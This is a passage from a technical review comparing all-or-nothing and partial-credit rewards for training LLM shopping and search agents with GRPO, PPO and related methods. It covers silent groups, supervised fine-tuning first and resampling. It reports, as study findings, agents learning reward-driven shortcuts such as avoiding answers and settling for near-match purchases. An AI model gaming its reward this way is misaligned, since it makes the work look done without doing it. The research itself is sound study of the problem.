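Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite tendency, that loose training favours completing the task over getting it right. This is plausible, because almost any purchase in the right category earns something under the loose reward, whereas under the product reward a jacket with both options wrong earns as little as no jacket. But the loose-trained agents bought more often only in the personalised scenarios, and in the multi-turn personalised scenario the difference was only 0.07 points.

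Their main explanation is the bottleneck principle, that multiplying the scores directs learning towards the weakest dimension. Options were the weakest dimension in all eight runs, so they should have gained most from the stricter reward.

In three of the four scenarios, however, the strict-trained agent's lead was larger on attributes than on options. It led by 3.5 points on attributes and 2.0 on options in the single-turn scenario, by 4.4 and 3.5 in the multi-turn one, and by 0.6 and 0.2 in the multi-turn personalised one. In the single-turn personalised scenario, its lead was larger on options, at 4.9 points against 2.4 on attributes.

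This test is slightly biased against the explanation, because every extra purchase raises the attribute score more than the option score. Among episodes that ended in a purchase, the attribute score rose more in two scenarios and the option score rose more in the other two (multi-turn and single-turn personalised). Those last two scenarios also had the clearest rise in full success, which fits the explanation, though four single runs are limited evidence.

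Matching attributes and matching options may also not be separate skills in this shop. Option names are often specific to one listing, such as "SHB610WCR White/Navy (Wide last)" for the badminton shoes. An agent that finds the right listing can get both the attributes and the options right, while one that settles for a similar shoe from another seller may match most attributes but not the colour. Consistent with this, at least 77% of the purchases with all options right were complete successes in every run in the table, since the full success rate is at least 77% of the average option score. A strict reward might therefore work mainly by making it less rewarding to settle for a near match.

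### Imitating successful rollouts first

Wang and colleagues also collected 6,000 successful rollouts from GPT-4.1 and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them for four epochs. They tested that model on its own and after further reinforcement learning with the strict reward. Full success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Scenario | Untrained | SFT only | Strict RL only | SFT, then strict RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
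| Single-turn | 14.13 | 32.47 | 30.19 | 38.89 |
| Multi-turn | 6.48 | 29.27 | 22.32 | 35.50 |
| Single-turn, personalised | 17.24 | 30.98 | 38.37 | 57.33 |
| Multi-turn, personalised | 13.63 | 30.49 | 28.29 | 34.35 |

SFT alone beat strict reinforcement learning alone in three of the four scenarios. In all four, the SFT agents completed more tasks than their teacher, GPT-4.1, likely in part because they imitated only its successes. SFT uses no reward, but discarding every failed rollout applies an all-or-nothing standard to the training data.

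SFT before reinforcement learning added between 6 and 19 points of full success, while switching from the loose to the strict reward added at most 5.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SFT adds information from a much stronger model. Still, the starting point mattered more here than the strictness of the reward.

The multi-turn results show that the loose score can be badly misleading. The SFT agent had a loose score of 45.6, below the loose-trained agent's 49.6 and the strict-trained agent's 53.9, but it completed more tasks than either. It made a purchase in only 62% of episodes, but 47% of its purchases were completely right, against 23% for the strict-trained agent. GPT-4.1's successful rollouts were long, and so were the SFT agent's, which averaged 29.1 steps with a limit of 40. Presumably it often ran out of steps before buying. Reinforcement learning after SFT cut the average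 to 8.1 steps and raised the purchase rate to 98%.

SFT lagged furthest behind reinforcement learning in the single-turn personalised scenario. The team used GPT-5 to classify errors in that scenario and found that the SFT agent ignored relevant information in the shopper's profile in 41.5% of episodes. The untrained model did so in 27.8%, the agent trained with the strict reward in 18.4%, and the agent trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning in 8.2%.

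The agent with both kinds of training completed 57.3% of tasks in that scenario, by far the best result in the study. Its loose score was only 2.4 points above that of the agent with strict reinforcement learning alone, but its full success rate was 19 points higher. It bought something in just 83% of episodes, but 69% of those purchases were completely right. Wang and colleagues never ran the loose reward after SFT, so there's no way to tell how much of the result depends on strictness, though a strict reward might be expected to produce such an agent because it gives little credit for a poor purchase.

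The experiment also compares only two graded rewards, with no all-or-nothing arm. It therefore can't show whether the partial credit in the product reward was useful or whether a reward of 1 or 0 would have worked just as well, particularly after SFT.

### Other trained shopping agents

Researchers have trained shopping agents with an all-or-nothing reward. The WebShop experiments in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) give 10 for a completed task, 0 for anything else and −0.1 for each invalid action, with groups of eight rollouts. Every training method in that comparison uses the same reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. The task may also be easier than finding the right product among 120 near-duplicates. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows the same WebShop set-up, describes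 an environment with only 1,000 products, where an untrained agent is presumably more likely to find the right one.

Many WebShop studies report both the average score and the success rate, which can rank agents differently. In one comparison from *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), plain GRPO had a score of 79.8 and a success rate of 63.3%, while a variant labeled GRPO+OPSD had a lower score (77.8) but a higher success rate (66.4%). Repeated runs are feasible on WebShop, since *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) averages its results there over three random seeds.

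In *ShoppingBench*, a second Alibaba group, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), trained an agent with a looser reward and reported both partial and full success. Their simulated shop has over 2.5 million products from the site Lazada, and the agent uses tools to search for products, view them, calculate discounts and look things up on the web. There are four kinds of task: finding one product, identifying a product through a factual question, finding one seller who stocks several products, and choosing a combination of products that fits a budget and the terms of a voucher.

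The partial measure is a relevance score for each product. With $F_t$ the set of features in the target and $F_p$ the set in the agent's choice, it is

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{title similar}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{price in range}] + |F_t \cap F_p|}{2 + |F_t|}$$

To succeed fully, an agent must reach a relevance of 1 for every product and meet any condition about the seller, the budget or the factual question. GPT-4.1 had a relevance of 72.8% on the voucher tasks but completed only 30.4% of them. The researchers read 60 of its failed rollouts, across all task types, and found that missing or mismatched attributes were the most common cause of failure.

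They then had GPT-4.1 attempt the 2,410 training tasks and kept only the fully successful rollouts, about half. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate these rollouts and then trained it further with GRPO. The reward was based on how well the agent's tool calls matched reference calls, not on the final purchase. It gave partial credit for the right tool name, parameter names and parameter values, with an extra point for valid format. An agent could therefore earn most of the reward for a search with one wrong filter.

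| Task type | Relevance, SFT only | Relevance, SFT then RL | Full success, SFT only | Full success, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 81.1 | 86.1 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| Factual question | 59.3 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| One seller, several products | 77.9 | 85.5 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Budget and voucher | 76.0 | 79.0 | 30.4 | 33.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised both measures on three kinds of task and lowered both on the fourth, factual questions. Overall full success rose from 43.6% to 48.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 48.2%. The fall on factual questions was nine tasks out of 150 and could be chance. The 14-point rise on seller tasks is hard to explain by the choice of test tasks. Partial credit therefore didn't prevent the agent from completing more tasks, at least when the reference calls came from a strong model's complete successes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues didn't train an agent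 with a strict reward for comparison.

An informal follow-up in ShopSimulator comes from FriendliAI's *qwen3.5 2b shopsimulator grpo rl500 1ep*, a model card for an individual developer's project. It reports that a 2-billion-parameter model completed 10.5% of 200 test tasks after SFT and 31.0% after GRPO. The developer changed how the shop sets prices, so the scores aren't comparable with the Alibaba team's, and the model attempted each task only once. The trained agent picked the right product in 40.0% of tasks, 9 points more than it completed, so some of its failures came after it had found the right listing, for instance from choosing the wrong size.

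### Does the score agree with human judgement?

All these results depend on an automatic score. WebShop's developers checked theirs by re-scoring 200 shopping rollouts by hand, 100 from average crowd workers and 100 from the best ones. They used the same formula but also gave credit for synonyms, so a product described as "easy carry" could count as lightweight.

For the average workers, the automatic score was 74.9 and the manual score was 76.3, with a correlation of 0.86. The gap was larger for the expert workers, whose automatic score was 81.5 and manual score was 89.9, with a correlation of 0.77. The automatic score did not exceed the manual score in any category. Almost all of the difference came from attributes and options. For example, the experts' attribute score rose from 78.1 to 88.2 when people did the matching.

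This is reasonable evidence for the loose score, but the developers did not run the same check on a product reward or on full success. The same mistakes would affect those measures more, since a single unrecognised option turns a full success into a failure. ShopSimulator's fuzzy matching should avoid some of these errors, though it may introduce others by accepting wrong matches.

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller check on 20 multi-turn tasks in which experts played the shopper and judged whether the purchase was right. Four models had almost the same success rates as with the simulated shopper; only DeepSeek-R1's differed, by 3.3 points. With human shoppers, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15% of the tasks, the SFT agent on 40% and the strict-trained agent on 35%. The check didn't include a loose-trained agent, so it doesn't show which reward people would prefer, and 20 tasks would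 be too few to detect a difference of a few points.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a strict score can be too strict. The buyer of the badminton shoes asks for blue and white, and the task's target colour is "White/Navy". In the sample rollout, the agent buys the same shoe in "White/Blue", in the right size and within budget, and few buyers would complain about that. The task has as many attributes and options as the jacket task, so if the matching program rejects the colour, the agent loses a seventh of the loose reward but half of the strict one.

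## When a strict reward leaves training without a signal

An agent can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if it sometimes succeeds. Under GRPO, if every rollout in a group scores 0, the model learns nothing from their rewards, even if some rollouts came much closer to succeeding than others. The only term left in the loss is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which pulls the model back towards its starting point.

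### How often every rollout fails

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its $G$ rollouts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.05$ and $G = 5$ this is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. A group in which every rollout succeeds is equally uninformative. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call both kinds of group silent and give their combined probability:

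$$P(\text{silent}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

| Success rate | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

They also work out how much a group contributes when it isn't silent. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, the update for that task is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

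where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the successful rollouts more likely and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the failed ones. The multiplier in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.4 for one success in five, 0.49 for two, and 0 for none. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a proposal mentioned earlier, doesn't help here. The multiplier becomes its own square, so a single success in five counts for 0.16 and an all-failure group still counts for 0.

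Suppose purchases B to E from the jacket example are the four rollouts in one group, with no perfect purchase among them. Their advantages would be:

| Purchase | Average | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: one option wrong | +0.76 | +1 | 0 |
| C: two attributes wrong | +0.15 | +1 | 0 |
| D: over the price cap | +0.76 | −1 | 0 |
| E: almost everything wrong | −1.68 | −1 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing reward scores all four purchases zero, so the model gets no update. Both graded rewards still rank the purchases, making B more likely and E less likely, though they differ on C and D. This gives the model something to learn from, although the purchases they make more likely are all failures, and an agent may get stuck at results like these.

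A reward that multiplies its factors can also leave a group of rollouts without a training signal. If the agent exceeds the price cap in every rollout, the price factor is always 0, so every reward is 0 no matter how well the jackets match otherwise.

Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, including those for problems that were too easy as well as too hard. In *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the share while training an agent to answer customers' questions for the travel company Fliggy. The agent made five rollouts per question, and a model judge gave each answer 1 or 0. About 60% of the questions in each batch produced no signal. A graded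 reward, with separate marks for working tool calls, format, accuracy and overlap with a reference answer, greatly reduced that share.

But having fewer silent groups doesn't necessarily make training better. Su and colleagues' model passed 59% of the test questions before any training, so many of its silent groups probably contained only successful rollouts. In those groups, the graded reward could separate the rollouts only by details such as how closely their wording matched the reference.

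### Three rewards for a small search agent

The clearest evidence that this matters for agents comes from nine training runs by Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden University. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, as a search agent on questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires linking two to four facts.

The three rewards were exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for well-formatted rollouts. Each update used 64 questions with five rollouts per question.

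In the first ten steps, between 4.5% and 4.8% of rollouts matched the reference exactly, whichever reward the run used. At that rate, the exact-match reward would give 0 to all five rollouts on almost 80% of questions. The true share was probably higher, because when questions vary in difficulty, more groups receive identical rewards than the average success rate suggests. At most about 14 of the 64 questions in an early update would therefore have provided a training signal.

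The researchers tested the agents on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which came from datasets they had not used in training. Their computing grant limited how long each run could be, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint up to step 180, which all nine runs reached. The results, averaged over the seven benchmarks, are in percent:

| Training reward | EM, seed 42 | EM, seed 43 | EM, seed 44 | Mean EM | Mean token-F1 | Mean containment |
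|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | | | 9.2 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Token-F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Token-F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.3 |

The agents trained on exact match scored lowest on every seed, even when measured by exact match. They also scored lowest on containment, which none of the three rewards measured. Training on exact match still roughly tripled the untrained model's score, so groups without a signal slowed learning but did not prevent it. The floor made no clear difference. It raised the score by 0.9 points on two seeds and lowered it by 1.0 on the other.

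Much of the strict reward's disadvantage came from rollouts that never reached an answer. On the four benchmarks that require linking facts, 22.8% of the rollouts from agents trained on exact match ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the floor. All the agents did best when they finished after two searches. In those rollouts, agents trained on exact match were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the floor. The agents trained on exact match therefore don't seem to have been worse at answering once they got that far, although this comparison leaves out more of their rollouts, which may have been on harder questions.

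A plausible explanation is that the rewards score wrong answers differently. At the start of training, 62% to 68% of rollouts hit the 8,192-token limit, and almost all of those produced no valid answer. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns 0, the same as no answer, so only the rare correct answers encourage the agent to finish. Under token-F1, a wrong answer earns something if it shares a word with the reference, and with the floor any well-formatted answer earns at least a little. By the end of training, only about 1% of rollouts in the two F1 conditions hit the limit, compared with 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% in the exact-match runs. On seed 44, training on token-F1 cut the average number of tool calls from 6.6 to 3.4, while exact match cut it only from 6.5 to 6.2.

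Jayadas and colleagues suspect that silent groups are the cause, but they could not test this directly because they did not log how much the rewards varied within each group. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients on every seed, as expected if silent groups were the cause, though other differences between the rewards could also explain this. None of the nine runs became numerically unstable, so instability is an unlikely cause. During training, the exact-match rate on the training questions peaked at 20% to 22% under all three rewards, which fits the silent-group explanation less well, though the peak of a noisy curve is a rough measure.

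The reward curves would have been a poor guide to which agent was best. On seed 44, the run with the floor had the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak exact-match rate during training, 20.5%. The token-F1 run had a peak reward of 0.314 and a peak exact-match rate of 21.9%, and the exact-match run had peaks of 0.216 and 21.6%. The floor raised the reward by rewarding wrong answers that were well formatted.

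The ranking is based on three seeds. If the choice of reward made no difference, the exact-match reward would come last on all three with probability $(1/3)^3$, or about 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen it in advance as the reward to test, but they had not registered a prediction that it would lose. Under the same assumption, the probability that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last on all three seeds is about 0.111.

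They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions on which they reported its score. This inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally, and they say only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and token-F1 on seed 44 is clearly larger than the effect. The exact-match agent on that seed later recovered, reaching 31.8% by step 310, slightly above the 30.9% of the agent trained with the floor but below the 35.2% of the agent trained on plain token-F1. The strict reward may therefore have been slower but no worse in the long run.

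### The opposite result with larger models

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that exact match was the better reward. They started from Search-R1, an established method that trains search agents on exact match, and changed the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. Their models were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. The training questions came from Natural Questions, which mostly needs a single search, and HotpotQA, which requires linking two facts. They tested on the same seven benchmarks as the Leiden team, with these average scores in percent:

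| Model | Training reward | Exact match | Token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| 7B | Token-F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| 7B | Token-F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| 3B | Exact match | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 3B | Token-F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 3B | Token-F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 40.0 |

At 7B, the agent trained on token-F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, even when token-F1 was the measure. At 3B, the difference was under one point on either measure.

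Xu and colleagues traced the problem to what they call answer avoidance. During training on token-F1, the score sometimes dropped sharply. The share of questions the agent answered dropped with it, while its accuracy on those it answered stayed about the same. Their explanation is that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the model learns the simpler behavior of not answering.

That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives 0 to both. It also gives 0 to many answers that token-F1 would partly reward, so an agent has more reason to attempt an answer under token-F1. Something else in the training must have started the collapse. Even before the collapse, answers averaged 2.85 tokens under token-F1 and 2.42 under exact match, but the researchers don't show that this difference was the cause.

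Their remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward when the agent did not search and another 0.1 when it did not answer:

$$R_{\text{F1+}} = \text{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

A wrong answer after a search now earns at least 0, while no answer earns −0.1. The penalties stopped the collapse, and the resulting agents were the best at both sizes. However, Xu and colleagues did not train an agent on exact match with the same penalties, so part of the lead over the exact-match agent could come from the penalties. At 7B, that lead was only 0.7 points when measured by exact match, and they report no repeated seeds. The gains on token-F1, 2.9 points at 7B and 4.8 at 3B, are more convincing.

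### A lenient check without partial credit

Song and colleagues had compared rewards at 7B a year earlier, as a side experiment to R1-Searcher, and found a large disadvantage for exact match. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on exact match, containment or token-F1, with 16 rollouts per question. The exact-match and containment rewards were 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and all three runs had the penalty of 2 for a wrong format. The table gives exact match on each test set and average containment, in percent:

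| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| Containment | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 59.5 |
| Token-F1 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 60.6 |

Containment, like exact match, gives no partial credit, but it accepts more answers as correct, and that was enough to recover nearly all of the difference. The problem in this experiment was therefore probably that exact match rejected too many acceptable answers. However, agents trained on containment often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the correct one.

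The damage also varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, the agent trained on exact match did slightly better than the one trained on containment, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 23 points behind, although the training data included questions from both sets. Its token-F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 30.0%, only one point above its exact match, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the references. This could be because the agent often gave no answer, but Song and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They ran each reward only once, so a single bad run could also explain the result.

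### What could explain the conflict?

Su and colleagues also compared exact match with a graded reward on short questions, using GRPO. Their graded reward measured word overlap with BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, and added points for format and for tool calls that a program could read. The four studies together give six comparisons. The last two columns show exact-match scores on the test sets, in percent. The test sets and averaging methods differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

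| Study | Model size | Training algorithm | Rollouts per question | Trained on exact match | Trained on graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | 5 | 27.1 | 30.5 |
| Su and colleagues | 3B | GRPO | 5 | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Su and colleagues | 7B | GRPO | 5 | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B | PPO | 1 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | PPO | 1 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
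| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | 16 | 36.3 | 53.0 |

The training algorithm could explain this, because exact match did better only under PPO, which doesn't use groups. PPO compares each reward with its second network's prediction. If that network predicts a 5% chance of success, a failure has an advantage of roughly −0.05 and a success roughly +0.95. A question the agent always fails can therefore still affect the update, but an all-or-nothing reward doesn't let PPO distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

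But groups that give no training signal can't explain the result with the widest gap. Song and colleagues trained their agent with Reinforce++, which in its usual form compares rewards across the whole batch, so a question on which all 16 rollouts fail still produces negative advantages. Yet their agent did far worse when trained on exact match.

A strict reward can still work when the algorithm compares rollouts in groups, as GRPO does. Xu and colleagues also compared three algorithms using the same exact-match reward. At 7B, average exact match was 43.7% with REINFORCE, 43.3% with GRPO and 42.2% with PPO. At 3B the order was the same, with 32.8%, 31.5% and 29.7%. GRPO was the least stable in training and often collapsed, but with only five rollouts per question it still scored higher than PPO. Song and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce++ using a token-F1 reward on an 8B model and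 found almost identical average containment, 59.0% and 58.9%.

How often the agent succeeds on its training questions may matter more. For the main stage of training, Song and colleagues chose hard questions that a related 7B model had needed at least ten attempts to solve, and more than half had needed over 20. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all 16 rollouts 44% of the time. MuSiQue, which the Leiden team used, is also hard. Xu and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA without selecting for difficulty, as did Su and colleagues, whose untrained 7B model already matched the reference on about 28% of test questions from those two datasets. At that rate, all five rollouts in a group would fail only about 20% of the time, and the graded reward added just 0.4 points.

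Their 3B model fits this explanation less well. It started at about 4% to 6% on the same two datasets, as low as the Leiden model, yet the graded reward added only 0.9 points. Its success rate may have risen quickly once it learned to use the search tool, since it reached about 30% on both datasets, while the Leiden agents never got much beyond 20% on their training questions. This remains a guess, because no study varied question difficulty and reward strictness together.

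Answer avoidance seems to be a separate problem. Jayadas and colleagues trained agents on plain token-F1, with no penalty for a missing answer, and the agents learned to answer more often. In one of those runs, exact match on the test questions fell steeply between steps 130 and 190, then recovered. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used plain token-F1, training a 7B model for 320 steps of GRPO, and their agent was competitive with others of its size.

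Jayadas and colleagues point out that neither model size nor the lack of a format floor predicts the collapse. PPO's second network is a plausible cause, because the runs that collapsed used PPO and the ones that did not used GRPO. Testing this would require training the same model on plain token-F1 with both algorithms. Until then, a penalty is a simple precaution. Zheng and colleagues already had one, since their reward of −1 for a wrong format also covers missing answer tags.

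With the penalties included, the graded rewards beat exact match in all six comparisons. All six used tasks with short factual answers, where a more lenient check and partial credit are hard to separate. A shopping task, by contrast, has several distinct requirements, so an agent has more ways to earn partial credit without completing the task.

### Keeping the reward strict

A trainer who wants an all-or-nothing reward can reduce the share of groups that give no signal, most simply by using larger groups. With a 5% success rate, raising the group size from five to 64 cuts that share from 77% to 4%. Bay and Yearick also calculated the average update from a group of a given size as a percentage of the update from a very large group. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight produces 54%, and reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts. At a 50% success rate, reaching 95% takes only 11. A fixed group size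 therefore uses too many rollouts on questions of medium difficulty and too few on hard ones.

Larger groups don't make successes more common, however. At a 5% success rate, 320 rollouts contain 16 successes on average, whether they form 64 groups of five or five groups of 64. The weight of each success does change. A single success in a group of five has an advantage of 2, while each of three successes in a group of 64 has an advantage of about 4.5. But with groups of 64, each update covers only five questions instead of 64. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group might have fixed the exact-match reward in their experiment, but they did not try one.

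Resampling is the other common remedy. *DAPO* (2025), a training method based on GRPO, introduced dynamic sampling. The trainer generates rollouts for more questions than it needs, discards every question on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed, and continues until the remaining questions fill the batch. In DAPO's own experiments, this reached the same performance in less time. DAPO used it mainly to deal with questions that had become too easy as training progressed.

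The discarded rollouts still use compute, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. With a 5% success rate and groups of five, a trainer has to generate about 4.4 groups for every one it keeps. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. Agent rollouts need even more resources because they also use tools. Zheng and colleagues needed a cluster of 50 servers to handle the searches and page visits for ordinary GRPO training, without any resampling.

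Another drawback is that resampling discards mostly hard questions. If the agent has a 1% success rate on a question, all five rollouts in a group fail 95% of the time, so the agent rarely trains on that question. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes giving harder questions more rollouts. Hard questions can be worth the extra rollouts. When Song and colleagues replaced their most difficult training questions with easier ones, average containment fell from 60.8% to 58.8%.

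*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling also changes the balance between successes and failures. With five rollouts and a 5% success rate, a failed rollout is in an all-failure group 81% of the time. Removing those groups makes the average push against a failed rollout about 5.4 times as strong, while the average push towards a successful one hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model mainly learns what to avoid on hard questions, and that this is inefficient. The calculation is right, but the removed failures contributed nothing, and the advantages in each mixed group still sum to zero, as they did before resampling. It therefore isn't clear that resampling makes any single group less useful.

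Su and colleagues replace silent groups with repeats of mixed groups from the same batch, which avoids generating extra rollouts. They favour tasks with low average rewards and a wide spread of rewards. Repeating a group multiplies its influence, so they also limit how much the repeats can count. On the Fliggy questions, the method raised the share of answers that passed the judge from 73.0% to 76.9%. When they chose the repeats at random and left out the limit, the share fell to 31.0%. They also trained with the method on the all-or-nothing reward, but they compared it with GRPO and PPO only under the graded reward, so how much it helps with a strict reward is unknown.

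Starting from an agent that succeeds more often may take less compute. Training the agent to imitate successful rollouts before reinforcement learning raises its success rate, as it did for the shopping agents. Changing the prompt can also help. Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long set of instructions with a short message, which raised the untrained model's exact match 6.6-fold, and a search over 12 wordings raised it by a further factor of roughly 1.7. If the original prompt had lowered success on the training questions by the same factor, the model would have started at about 0.4%, and 98% of groups of five rollouts would have given no training signal under the exact-match reward.

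Trainers can also choose tasks to suit the model. Wan and colleagues adjust the difficulty of their training set using pass@k, the chance that the starting model solves a task at least once in $k$ attempts. Tasks that it never solves would give no training signal at first. Song and colleagues instead began with a short training stage on 350 questions, in which they rewarded searching and correct format and ignored the answer. Without that stage, their Llama model answered from memory and did not search.

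The success rate also depends on which answers the check accepts. A check more lenient than exact match can turn some zeros into ones while keeping the reward all-or-nothing. When Wan and colleagues replaced token-F1 with the verdict of an inexpensive LLM judge, their 7B agent improved substantially over three runs. The training judge and the stronger model that graded the final tests agreed on 97.6% of answers, so some of the improvement may reflect training on nearly the same measure used for testing.

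## When partial credit holds the agent at half-right results

If a graded reward gives partial credit to failures that are much more common than complete successes, the agent may learn to produce those failures reliably and then stop improving.

### Failures that training encourages

Suppose all five purchases from the jacket example are rollouts in one GRPO group. Subtracting the group's mean reward from each score gives these advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

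| Purchase | Average | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything right | +0.257 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| B: one option wrong | +0.114 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| C: two attributes wrong | −0.029 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| D: over the price cap | +0.114 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| E: almost everything wrong | −0.457 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Under the average reward, the update makes B and D more likely as well as A, and these two failures receive 47% of the group's positive advantage. Under the product, the failures B and C receive 25%. The all-or-nothing reward gives only A a positive advantage, but it gives B the same negative advantage as E. *Learning from Failures* (2026) criticises GRPO with 0/1 rewards because, once a group contains a success, every failure gets the same negative advantage, however much of the task it got right.

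A positive advantage for a failure isn't necessarily a mistake, because it disappears as the agent improves, provided the agent keeps making some purchases like A in the meantime. In a group of four As and four Bs, for example, the mean average-style reward is 0.929, so each B has an advantage of −0.071.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often GRPO reinforces failures. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers to a coding or mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect. The reward was 1 for clearly preferring the correct answer, 0.5 for slightly preferring it, −1 for a tie or a slight preference for the wrong answer, and −2 for a strong preference for the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the group's mean reward was −1.125, so a response that slightly preferred the wrong answer had an advantage of +0.125. A group of eight has this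 mean if seven responses receive −1 and one receives −2, in which case all eight are wrong but the update makes seven of them more likely. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct rollout can also get a negative advantage when the reward adds other terms to correctness. Suppose the format is worth 0.3 and the answer 0.7. If three rollouts score 1 and a fourth gives the right answer in the wrong format, the fourth scores 0.7, below the mean of 0.925, so training discourages it.

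### How a common result crowds out a rare one

Shang and colleagues, at Princeton, analysed what happens when a mediocre output is common and a correct one is rare. Their mathematical model has one prompt and a finite set of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its feature vector, and the policy is a linear softmax:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\exp(\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle)}{\sum_z \exp(\langle \phi(z), \theta \rangle)}$$

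The inner product $\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle$ is the output's logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps, so there is no sampling noise. In the basic case the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so encouraging one output doesn't directly change the logit of another. Each logit then changes at the rate

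$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta_t \rangle = \pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V(\theta_t)\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. The push on an output is its probability times its advantage. A common output with a small advantage can therefore get a stronger push than a rare output with a large one.

Shang and colleagues simulated this with five outputs: a correct one with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and three bad ones with −1. In one run, the correct output started with a probability of 5%, the mediocre one with 50%, and each bad one with 15%, so the average reward was 0. The initial push was 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the correct output and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on the mediocre one, which is eight times as strong.

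The correct output's logit rises, but its probability falls, because a softmax probability depends on how the other logits change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\pi(y) = \pi(y)\Bigl(\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z)\Bigr)$$

With the starting values above, the sum is 0.135, which is larger than the correct output's own push of 0.05. The correct output therefore becomes less likely from the start of training, even though it has the highest advantage.

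If the mediocre output instead gets a reward of −1, like the bad ones, the average reward starts at −0.9. The correct output then has an advantage of 1.9 and a push of 0.095, while the mediocre output has a push of −0.05, so the correct output's probability rises immediately.

The simulations followed this pattern. When the mediocre output earned 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stagnated, but when it earned −1, the policy moved directly towards the correct output. The delay was longer when the correct output started with a probability of 5% than with 10% or 15%. Shang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced exact gradients with sampled outputs and REINFORCE.

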